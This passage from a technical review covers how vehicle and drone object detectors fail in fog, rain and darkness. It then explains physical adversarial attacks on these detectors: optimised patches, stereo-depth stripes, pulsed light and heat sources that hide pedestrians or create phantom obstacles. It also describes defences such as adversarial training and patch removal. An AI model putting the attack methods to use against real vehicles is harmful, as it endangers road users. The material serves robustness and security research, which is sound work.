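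The average can also hide a total failure in one condition. In the *AegisBench* tests on SARD, a set of drone images of people acting as casualties, YOLOv11 found 89% of the people in clean images, 86% in simulated heavy rain and none in simulated low light.

### VisionFault-350K

Pasandideh and colleagues used generative AI to create VisionFault-350K, a dataset of 350,751 corrupted images. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, generated 7,950 usable descriptions of faults such as lens distortion, motion blur, ice and tunnel darkness. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 then redrew pictures from a small robot's camera to match the descriptions.

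The experiments ran three small detectors on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano and measured retention, the share of objects detected in normal images that the detector still found in faulty ones. The table gives averages for the object-detection runs, with changes relative to normal operation.

| | YOLOv10s | YOLOv11s | YOLO2026n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 89.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Power | +0.01 W | +0.89 W | +1.41 W |
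| Memory | −266 MB | −117 MB | −168 MB |
| Temperature | +4.6 °C | +6.2 °C | +5.9 °C |
| Frames per second | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| 95th-percentile latency | +1.6 ms | −0.9 ms | −0.9 ms |

The graphics processor was busy 23 to 24% of the time with all three, as expected, since these networks do almost the same arithmetic whatever the image shows. A computer therefore cannot detect a blinded camera from its own workload. The differences in power probably come from the models and the baseline runs rather than from the faults.

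The retention figures are weak evidence about road vehicles because the original pictures were taken in an indoor warehouse, by a robot that always followed its line in the same direction. The ice and fog were added to these scenes. An image generator can also alter or erase the object, so a "miss" may be correct. Retention ignores false positives, and the averages mix mild faults with severe ones. In the worst group of 129 images, YOLOv10s kept only 70% of its detections.

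### Real weather and real darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad conditions. The middle columns show how much of its clear-weather AP50 each detector lost.

| Detector | AP50, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average AP50 on ACDC |
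|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 44% |
| YOLOv8m | 67% | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 50% |
| YOLO11m | 68% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 51% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 45% |
| DETR | 28% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 19% |

Faster R-CNN has the best relative score, but YOLO11m is still more accurate in bad weather.

The losses at night depend heavily on two rare classes. The score gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's score falls by 27% at night, compared with 54% for all four classes. The share of people it found still fell from 55% to 36%.

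All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, presumably because the two datasets differ in other ways and the fog images contain only 23 buses. Separating the effect of the fog from the change of dataset would require clear-weather images from the same streets.

Person detectors for drones did worse in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated dusk by removing about 95% of the light and adding noise. A two-stage detector, a YOLO model and a transformer then found none of the people in either of two datasets. Some of the loss comes from the detectors, since at a milder level of darkening Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in high-altitude pictures in which the transformer found none. In 300 real night images from another drone dataset, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people, although these were city scenes unlike its training data, and there was no daytime comparison.

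When no boxes appear, an operator cannot tell whether the field is empty or the detector has missed something. Glare is easier to notice because it also causes false alarms. Simulated glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false positives on SARD from 33 to 655.

### Noise on 8-bit networks

Earlier sections showed that INT8 limits the damage from bit flips, but it can increase the accuracy lost to image noise. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO images with added noise, blur, low contrast and compression. Under moderate noise, the medium model lost 31.6% of its mAP in FP32 and 36.1% in INT8. Because the INT8 version also started from a lower score, its mAP on noisy images was about 0.31, compared with 0.36 in FP32. Under blur, low contrast and compression, the relative losses were mostly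 similar in the two formats.

Model size affected robustness to noise more than number format did. In FP32, the same noise reduced the smallest model's mAP by 59% and the largest model's by 27%, which is a disadvantage for small computers that can only run small models.

Choosing the INT8 scales using an equal mix of clean and degraded images made almost no difference, except for the largest model under noise. FP16 matched FP32's accuracy and ran slightly faster than INT8 at every model size on the desktop graphics card tested. INT8 is still the natural choice on chips built for 8-bit arithmetic.

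### Training on corrupted images

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and takes no extra time on the vehicle. Michaelis and colleagues cite evidence that training on one kind of corruption does not help against others. They instead repainted each training image in the style of a random painting, which destroys textures and pushes the network to rely on shapes.

Training on both the original and the repainted images raised Faster R-CNN's relative score on Cityscapes from 33% to 47%, and its clean score barely changed (36.4 before, 36.3 after). The same training lowered the clean score on COCO from 36.3 to 34.6. Training on repainted images alone lowered the clean Cityscapes score to 28.5.

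Choosing how strongly to corrupt the training data also involves a compromise. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, found that training on mild corruption gave more trustworthy confidence scores, while training on severe corruption helped more in extreme conditions.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to fix the detectors' failure to find people at dusk by training them on milder darkness. At the darkest level, which the training had not included, the detectors then found 6 to 19% of the people instead of none. Faster R-CNN also improved slightly under the other corruptions, while the transformer became clearly worse in 17 of 24 conditions. On the real night images, YOLOv11 found 4 people, up from 2.

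### Restoring the image first

Restoration tries to undo the damage before the detector sees the image. For haze, this means solving the formula above for $J$:

$$J=\frac{I-A(1-t)}{t}.$$

In the example with the pedestrian at 70 m, this turns brightness levels of 160 and 180 back into 40 and 120. But it also divides the camera's noise by $t$, so an error of 2 levels becomes 8. The system also has to estimate $t$ for every pixel, and errors in that estimate distort the result. Where glare has saturated the pixels, the original brightness is lost, and any values a neural network fills in are guesses.

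Michaelis and colleagues note that restoration methods tend to work for only one type of distortion, so a vehicle would need several and a way to choose between them. Each also takes time away from detection. If restoration uses 10 ms of a 33 ms frame, the detector has to be smaller, and smaller detectors are more sensitive to noise.

### Adding another sensor

Radar and lidar supply their own illumination, so darkness hardly affects them, and radar also works well in fog. How much they help a camera-based system depends on how it combines the sensors. If the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 20%, a system that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses only 2%, but it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. A system that requires both to agree misses 28%. The 2% figure is optimistic because heavy snow or a small, partly hidden child can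 make both sensors miss at once.

Infrared cameras work in the dark, but *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports large performance losses for infrared detectors under simulated fog and frost.

Regulators are examining what happens without a second type of sensor. Tesla removed the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA was investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's driving system was active and sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras (快科技, 2026, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage). The investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, does not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes.

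### Noticing that the camera is degraded

Some sensor-health checks are simple. A frame counter reveals dropped or repeated frames, a pixel that never changes is probably dead, and a drone can use a light meter to detect when it is too dark to search.

Blur, haze and dirt need a more general check. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, attach a small extra network to a detector's feature maps:

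1. During training, it learns to give similar codes to different scenes with the same damage, and different codes to images with different damage.
2. The average code of clean images serves as the reference.
3. In operation, the distance from this reference is the degradation score, and a score above a fixed threshold triggers an alarm.

The evaluation measures how often the new monitor gives a randomly chosen degraded image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is chance. With YOLOv10, it did so 89% of the time for the mildest simulated corruption and 97% for the strongest. The best monitor based on the detector's own outputs reached only 78%, partly because such a monitor has no confidence scores to check when the detector finds no objects. In real heavy rain, snow and fog, the new monitor reached 64 to 91%, and 72 to 97% after training with simulated weather.

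The score measures how unusual the image quality is, not whether the detector fails. A new camera may need a new threshold. Averaging the score over several seconds removes many false alarms. The added delay matters little in fog but is too long for sudden glare.

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle responds. With the earlier dry-road braking figures, a car that can reliably detect obstacles 30 m ahead can drive at 58 km/h, but must slow to 39 km/h if fog halves that distance. If a driver is responsible, the warning has to be noticeable. NHTSA's inquiry also covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change its degradation alert from red to yellow and remove the sound.

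### Whether simulated corruption predicts real corruption

Simulation is useful for ranking networks, but less useful for predicting how well one will work on a foggy road. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared the scores of many segmentation networks on simulated corruption with their scores on the real images in ACDC. The correlation was 0.76 overall and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night. Scores in real fog correlated more strongly with scores on simulated frost (0.68) than with scores on simulated fog.

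One reason may be that simple filters ignore distance. Real fog hides a far car more than a near one, and real night scenes have headlights and street lamps as well as less daylight. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer set of 20 corruptions that account for scene geometry.

Even when simulated scores correlate highly with real ones, they do not reliably predict real performance. Michaelis and colleagues found that training with repainted images helped in real rain, snow and darkness, but much less than in simulation. The relative score for real night driving rose only from 72% to 75%. This result and the two extra people in the *AegisBench* night images are good reasons to test every remedy on real images before relying on it.

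### Whether robustness to noise protects against attacks

Random noise mostly cancels out, while an attacker can choose changes that all push a detector's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is computed from 10,000 pixel values by adding half of them and subtracting the other half. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by one brightness level typically shifts the score by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An attacker who knows which pixels are subtracted can shift it by 10,000 with changes of the same size. A detector can therefore tolerate strong random noise and still fail when an attacker makes much smaller changes.

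*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors and found no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption. The evidence is weak because the comparison used each detector's worst score under any corruption, and simulated motion blur and fog brought nearly all of those scores close to zero. The attacks also changed pixels across the whole image, so the result may not apply to printed patches.

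Training against adversarial attacks does not reliably help with bad weather. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that such training can make a network less robust to natural changes in its data under some conditions and more robust under others.

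## How adversarial attacks on detectors work

An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes a network fail. It uses the same method as training, but adjusts the image instead of the weights.

### Why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers

A classifier outputs one list of scores for the whole image, so an attacker only has to make a wrong class outscore the right one. A detector outputs thousands of candidate boxes, and many of them can cover the same person. For example, in a 640-pixel image, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers about 80 cells across the three grids of a YOLO detector with a conventional head, and each cell can produce a box. This detector relies on non-maximum suppression, so if the attacker suppresses only the most confident box, it keeps the next most confident one. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker must therefore push all of these boxes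 below the confidence threshold. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers. Creating a phantom object is easier in this respect, because a single confident box is enough.

The attack also has to keep working as the car approaches. A car at 50 km/h takes 2.7 seconds to get from 60 m away to the 23 m stopping distance calculated earlier. In that time its camera records about 80 frames, and the pedestrian's image grows 2.6-fold. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 cm wide is only 7 pixels wide in the image at the start and 17 at the end, so fine details in the pattern never reach the network.

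### What attackers want and what they know

Attacks on detectors have four main aims:

- Hiding a real object causes a false negative.
- Creating an object causes a false positive, for which the vehicle may brake hard.
- Mislabelling keeps the box but changes the class, for example from one speed limit to another.
- Misplacing keeps the object in the list but shifts its box or its estimated distance.

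*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys eight types of attack, which target the training data, the model or the input. They include poisoning the training data, copying the model and intercepting data between components. One type, called evasion, needs no access to the car's computer because it changes only what the sensors record.

Examples of evasion vary widely in sophistication. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another used reflective patches that take effect only in a car's headlights. Many cameras read out their pixels row by row, so flickering LEDs can put stripes across a traffic sign in the camera image that people at the scene can't see. Natural-looking posters on the road surface made 3D detectors report objects that didn't exist. The simplest method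 is to show a picture of a pedestrian on a screen, which requires no optimisation because the picture already looks like a pedestrian.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker either tries many patterns on the target or optimises a pattern on a substitute network and hopes it also works on the target. Keeping the weights secret is weak protection, because developers often start from public YOLO weights and attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from its outputs.

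### The search for a pattern

Let $P$ be the pattern, $x$ an image and $t$ a random viewing condition, such as a certain size, angle and brightness. To hide an object, the attacker looks for the $P$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\max_i s_i\big(x\oplus t(P)\big)\right],$$

where $x\oplus t(P)$ is the image with the pattern added under that condition and $s_i$ are the confidence scores of the candidate boxes. The maximum deals with the large number of boxes. Once the search has lowered the highest score, another box has the highest score and the search lowers that one. The average over images and conditions, written $\mathbb{E}$, prevents the pattern from working in only one photograph. To create an object, the attacker raises a score instead.

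The search needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could paint over the whole pedestrian. A pixel perturbation may change every pixel, but only slightly, for example by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Applying it requires access to the image between the camera and the network, and someone with that access could also replace the image. Pixel perturbations are therefore more useful for measuring a network's worst-case sensitivity than for modelling a roadside attack. An adversarial patch may have any colours but covers only a limited area, and the attacker can print it and carry it into the scene.

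Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this principle to hide people, who vary much more in appearance than the stop signs that earlier attacks targeted. They optimised a patch about 40 cm square against YOLOv2. Two extra terms in the objective penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

When the patch was pasted into test photographs, YOLOv2 detected 26% of the people it had detected in the original photographs. With a patch of random noise, it still detected 87%. A patch that lowered only the score for the class "person" was much less effective than one that lowered the score for the presence of any object, and YOLOv2 still detected 78% of the people. One of the other patches came to look like a teddy bear, which is also one of YOLOv2's classes.

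The printed patch also hid people on video, but Thys and colleagues give no success rate. It had to be in the right position on the body and did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Later attacks used T-shirts and camouflage for several parts of the body instead of cardboard, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) recounts. Others used patches that looked like ordinary designs or still worked when cloth creased. Recent work focuses on patches that transfer between detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests its patches on seven detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimises each patch on two detectors at once and reports that the patches greatly reduce the accuracy of detectors not used in the optimisation.

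### From digital images to printed patches

The adversarial patch that works best in digital images may not work best on a real car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector that finds cars from above. In digital images, printed strips around the car were most effective and lowered the detector's score by up to 86%. In physical tests, a sheet on the roof worked better because it stayed visible more consistently, and it left the score at 20 to 34% of its normal value. Simulating weather while optimising the patches did not necessarily make them more effective.

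Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how the success of a fixed patch depends on the camera's position. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed each from about 300 positions. For comparison, they pasted the patch digitally into images of the same scenes, which is how many studies estimate whether a patch will work in the physical world.

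| Distance | Viewing angle | Success of the printed patch | Success of the pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 63% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 61% | 44% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 67% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 25% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% |

The overall averages are close, at 45% for the printed patches and 52% for the pasted ones, but pasting produced large errors in both directions. At close range and a steep angle, it predicted a serious threat where there was almost none. Beyond 3 m, it underestimated the threat.

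These figures are for an image classifier. Most of the distances are also too short to matter on the road, since a car at 50 km/h covers 3 m in about 0.2 seconds. Yuan and Zhang also attacked two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in 3D reconstructions of real driving scenes. The patches could hide traffic signs when viewed from favourable positions, but the effect dropped quickly as the view changed, and the positions that worked differed between the two detectors.

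### Stripes that shift stereo depth

Some attacks exploit the way a sensor produces its data, before any detector processes it. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the point shifts by $d$ pixels between them, its distance is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the two lenses. With $f=1{,}000$ and $B=0.2$ m, a car 10 m away shifts by 20 pixels. Suppose the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Each stripe looks like its neighbours, so shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels match almost equally well, and they correspond to distances of 13.3, 10 and 8 m.

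Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to make a ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, place obstacles up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were. The detector's box in the image can still be perfect, and no reasonable planner buffer makes up for a depth error this large. Three depth-estimation networks had a similar weakness, and the team also tested a model that combines stereo with lidar.

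*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. At 30 frames per second, that is 15 frames, so a tracker that waits for three consecutive detections would not have prevented it. Simulations showed that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. According to the same article, ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error by accident.

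Repetition alone does not always fool stereo depth estimation. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 m away and was estimated to be 7.1 m away. Repetition makes several distances plausible but doesn't determine which one the algorithm outputs. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their control over the output to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration.

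### Pulsed light

Many cameras handle high contrast by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. The short exposures preserve bright areas and the long ones dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays constant. A pulsing lamp adds different amounts of light to different exposures, so the merged image can come out too bright, too dark or low in contrast.

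Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight cameras in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. In low light with the lamp 2 m away, 50% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 34% from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured brightness. Steady light brightens the image, so this comparison overstates the effect. Compared with the unlit scene, the Wyze camera's median brightness fell only from 11.2 to 9.0. A camera without HDR also produced many dark frames, so HDR's merging of exposures can't explain all of the effect.

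They also tested a parked car running openpilot, with the lamp 3 m in front of it. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of the frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, though glare obscured parts of the scene. Openpilot's display stopped showing a planned or blocked path, but the experiment did not establish which component failed or whether a detector missed anything.

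The effect weakened with distance and nearly disappeared on the iPhone at 239 lux, roughly the light level of a dim office, so this is mainly a threat at night. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found a related effect from vehicles' ordinary flashing lights, which make detectors' confidence scores fluctuate, including in commercial driver-assistance systems. The problem is worse in low light.

### Heat

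Thermal cameras work in complete darkness, but they have to compress thousands of temperature levels into 256 brightness levels. Suppose a scene ranges from 0 to 40 °C and the compression is linear. A pedestrian 10 °C warmer than the background then stands out by 64 levels. If a heat source extends the range to 200 °C, the difference shrinks to 13 levels.

A heat lamp can make a pedestrian fade from a thermal camera's image when temperatures in the scene vary widely. Cameras normally use nonlinear compression to prevent such fading, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heat is On* that common compression methods become linear in these scenes. The attack lowered mean average precision by up to 50% for thermal pedestrian detectors and 45% for models that combine thermal and visible images.

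A second weakness is in the calibration, which many thermal cameras repeat every two to five minutes. A person-shaped heat source in view during calibration can leave an imprint that the detector reports as a pedestrian minutes after the source has gone. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks made detectors miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and report false obstacles in up to 91%. The attacker needs to know how the camera processes its images, but not which detector the car uses.

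Attackers can also heat or cool parts of the scene directly. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) cites an attack in which a board of light bulbs costing about $5 lowered a YOLOv3 detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in infrared video. This approach requires less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene. The survey notes that vehicles often give thermal detections more weight when visible contrast is poor, so these attacks do the most harm when the visible-light camera is least able to correct the resulting errors.

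### From missed frames to traffic violations

An attack with a high success rate per frame may have no effect on how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs altered by published attacks, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and used these rates in a driving simulator. The attacks had success rates of up to 71%, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph because it always detected the sign often enough before the braking point for the tracker to retain it.

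The 71% figure is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges up to 45 m, and the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. The published detection rates imply that YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time by the same measure, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points.

Attacks can still succeed against cars that use trackers. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size as the car approaches, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points.

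### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In a broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models from major brands. They generated the patterns on substitute networks because the cars' software is secret. Only two of the 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car succeeded in all three runs, and the rest failed every time. This is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

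One possible reason is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if the sign was in view for one second and then disappeared for a minute. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment succeeds overall in 35% of cases, while a creating attack with a 10% chance at each moment succeeds in 65%.

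Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Memory is also less useful for detecting pedestrians, who don't stay where the car first detected them. The tests took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, so they provide little evidence of how the cars would perform at night or at higher speeds.

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen publicly demonstrated an attack on a surveillance camera rather than a driving system. He covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose software identifies vehicles. The camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was A Car*. This was a single test, which followed about 31 million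 attempts on a computer. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often doesn't beat several others.

Schneier (2026) points out in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that software updates may also defeat the patterns on clothing meant to confuse face recognition, which is a good reason not to rely on such clothing for privacy. The possibility of updates is less reassuring for a carmaker, because an attacker can update the pattern too.

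### Attacking several sensors

A printed patch designed to fool a camera doesn't change the shape that a lidar measures, so a second sensor can expose many attacks. As in bad weather, the rule for combining the sensors involves a trade-off. Requiring both sensors to detect an object makes it easier for an attacker to hide real objects, while accepting a detection from either one makes it easier to create false ones.

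Attackers can also target the combination of sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that sends a lidar false signals consistent with the objects in the camera image, so checking the two sensors against each other doesn't reveal the attack. The heat attack also reduced the accuracy of models that combine thermal and visible images, even though the visible images were intact. Adding a sensor therefore makes an attack harder only if the system can still work when that sensor's data are wrong.

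The experiments on patches, light and heat measure what an attack can do once someone attempts it. To convert a success rate into failures per hour, as researchers do for neutron strikes, engineers would also need to know how often attackers try. Engineers can count occurrences only for accidental causes, such as striped fences, flashing lights and hot objects.

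## Training against adversarial patches and removing them

Engineers can protect a detector from adversarial patches in two main ways. They can train the network on images containing patches so that patches affect it less, or they can find and remove any patch in each camera image before detection. Both methods work well against patches optimised on an unprotected detector, but they often do much worse against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

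### Putting the attack into the training

Adversarial training runs the attacker's search during training. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is a training image, $y$ its labelled boxes, $\delta$ a change to the image from an allowed set $S$, and $L$ the training loss of the network $f_\theta$. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from attacked images.

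A detector's loss adds up the class and position errors for every object, so the inner search needs more computation than it does for a classifier. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, calculate how much computation a detector would need with an older classifier method, which finds a good position for the patch in $t$ steps and optimises its pattern in $k$ steps. With $n$ objects in the image, each weight update would take $n(t+k)$ passes through the network. For five people, ten position steps and ten pattern steps, that is 100 passes instead of one.

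PBCAT avoids most of this extra computation by using a single backward pass to work out both how to change the weights to lower the loss and how to change the pixels to raise it. It reuses each batch of images eight times and strengthens the attack a little each time. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint noise alone. The trained network is as fast as an ordinary one and needs no extra memory.

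### PBCAT

PBCAT combines a visible patch with faint noise over the whole image. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Place a square at a random position in an object's box, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to locate objects by their patches.
2. Divide the square into 64 small ones and keep the 32 in which pixel changes affect the loss most.
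3. Change the pixels in these squares by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, and all pixels in the image by up to 4.

For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the square is 30 pixels wide. PBCAT keeps half of the square, which covers 12% of the box. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector still learns from normal objects too.

The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people. AdvPatch is the patch by Thys and colleagues from the previous section. AdvTexture covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes such a pattern look like camouflage. Li and colleagues optimised each attack against the network under test.

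| Training | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | – | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against patches, while training on faint noise helped against every attack. Doubling the width of the training patches lowered the scores for all three attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy so much of the object that the network has little left to learn from.

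The benefit varies between detectors. The one-stage detector FCOS scored 53.9% against AdvPatch after ordinary training and only 58.0% after PBCAT. The transformer detector DN-DETR reached 56.3% against AdvPatch but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

PBCAT's results include no YOLO network because the method starts from an adversarially trained backbone, and nobody had published one for YOLO. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, trained a YOLOv8 against faint noise. They had to replace its backbone with a ResNet-50 because the original lost too much accuracy. Even then, the hardened YOLOv8 scored only 66% on normal photographs of people, compared with 96% for a hardened Faster R-CNN.

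### Improving patch and detector in turn

An attacker can also optimise a new patch against a hardened detector. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on images with this patch, and then optimised a new patch against the hardened detector. They alternated these steps for five rounds of hardening in total.

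Hardening barely affected the detector on normal images, where its average precision for people, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, was 0.59 before and 0.58 or 0.59 afterwards. Plain grey squares on the people lowered it to 0.52 by covering part of them. In the simplest version of the experiment, with one patch per round, adversarial patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average over all combinations of patches and networks, and by 0.16 for the worst combination. Later networks did better on average, but none of the four versions fully restored the score to the level with grey squares.

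When each training round used three new patches and none of the old ones, each network was worse than its predecessor at resisting the patches the predecessor had trained on. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this problem, but it makes the set grow with every round. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on an RTX 4090.

These results are weaker evidence against PBCAT than they seem, because Bayer and colleagues trained on a few finished patches, while PBCAT updates its attack at every step. A network can learn to ignore a few patterns without becoming robust to others. More worryingly, when training used only the newest patches, second-round patches did more damage than first-round ones to 21 other, unhardened YOLO models. An attacker could therefore use one company's hardened detector to make better patches against another company's unhardened one.

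### Finding the patch and removing it

Removal defences leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first. Many look for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

A window of 64 equally bright pixels has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 64 different brightness levels has 6. Adversarial patches tend to have high entropy because the optimisation fills them with fine, varied detail. A well-known defence called Jedi uses this, and *SpaNN* (2025) gives the steps of a version that also raises an alarm:

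1. Calculate the entropy around each pixel.
2. Keep the regions above a threshold derived from clean images.
3. Use a small network to turn these regions into a mask.
4. Fill in the masked area and run the detector again.
5. Report an attack if the result differs from that for the original image.

Other defences examine the detector's feature maps. A small patch has to outweigh everything else in view, which often produces unusually large values in these maps, much as a bit flip does. The defence Zmask looks for these values and masks the part of the image that causes them.

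Zhang and colleagues' filter uses a wavelet transform to find strong contrast at several scales. At the finest scale, it compares neighbouring pixels in 2 × 2 blocks. If the two left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the two right ones 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the horizontal contrast is ½(0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.4. This is above the threshold of 0.17, so the filter blurs the area. A plain coat with values of 0.40 and 0.42 has a contrast of only 0.02, so the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter then repeats the comparison on coarser versions of the image to find larger patterns.

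### PatchBlock and DisPatch

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a removal defence for embedded devices. It divides the image into overlapping blocks 50 pixels wide and measures how strongly the pixels in each block depend on those in neighbouring blocks, because this dependence is unusually high in patches. It then finds the outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the blocks into groups and isolate unusual blocks after only a few splits. PatchBlock breaks each suspicious block down into simple patterns and keeps only the strongest, which preserves 85 to 90% of the information but disrupts the attack.

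PatchBlock runs on the CPU, so the graphics processor can work on another frame meanwhile. This raises the frame rate but doesn't shorten the delay for any single frame. For person detection, cleaning one image took 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 m and 19 m in these times, on top of its 23 m stopping distance.

PatchBlock raised YOLOv4's score for people in the INRIA photographs from 14.28% to 92.86% when the images contained a published patch. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14 people, so the test may have been very small. Larger tests with image classifiers also showed a clear benefit. On the Jetson Orin, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 3% to 68%, compared with 80% without an attack. The experiments used published attacks and did not include patches redesigned to evade PatchBlock.

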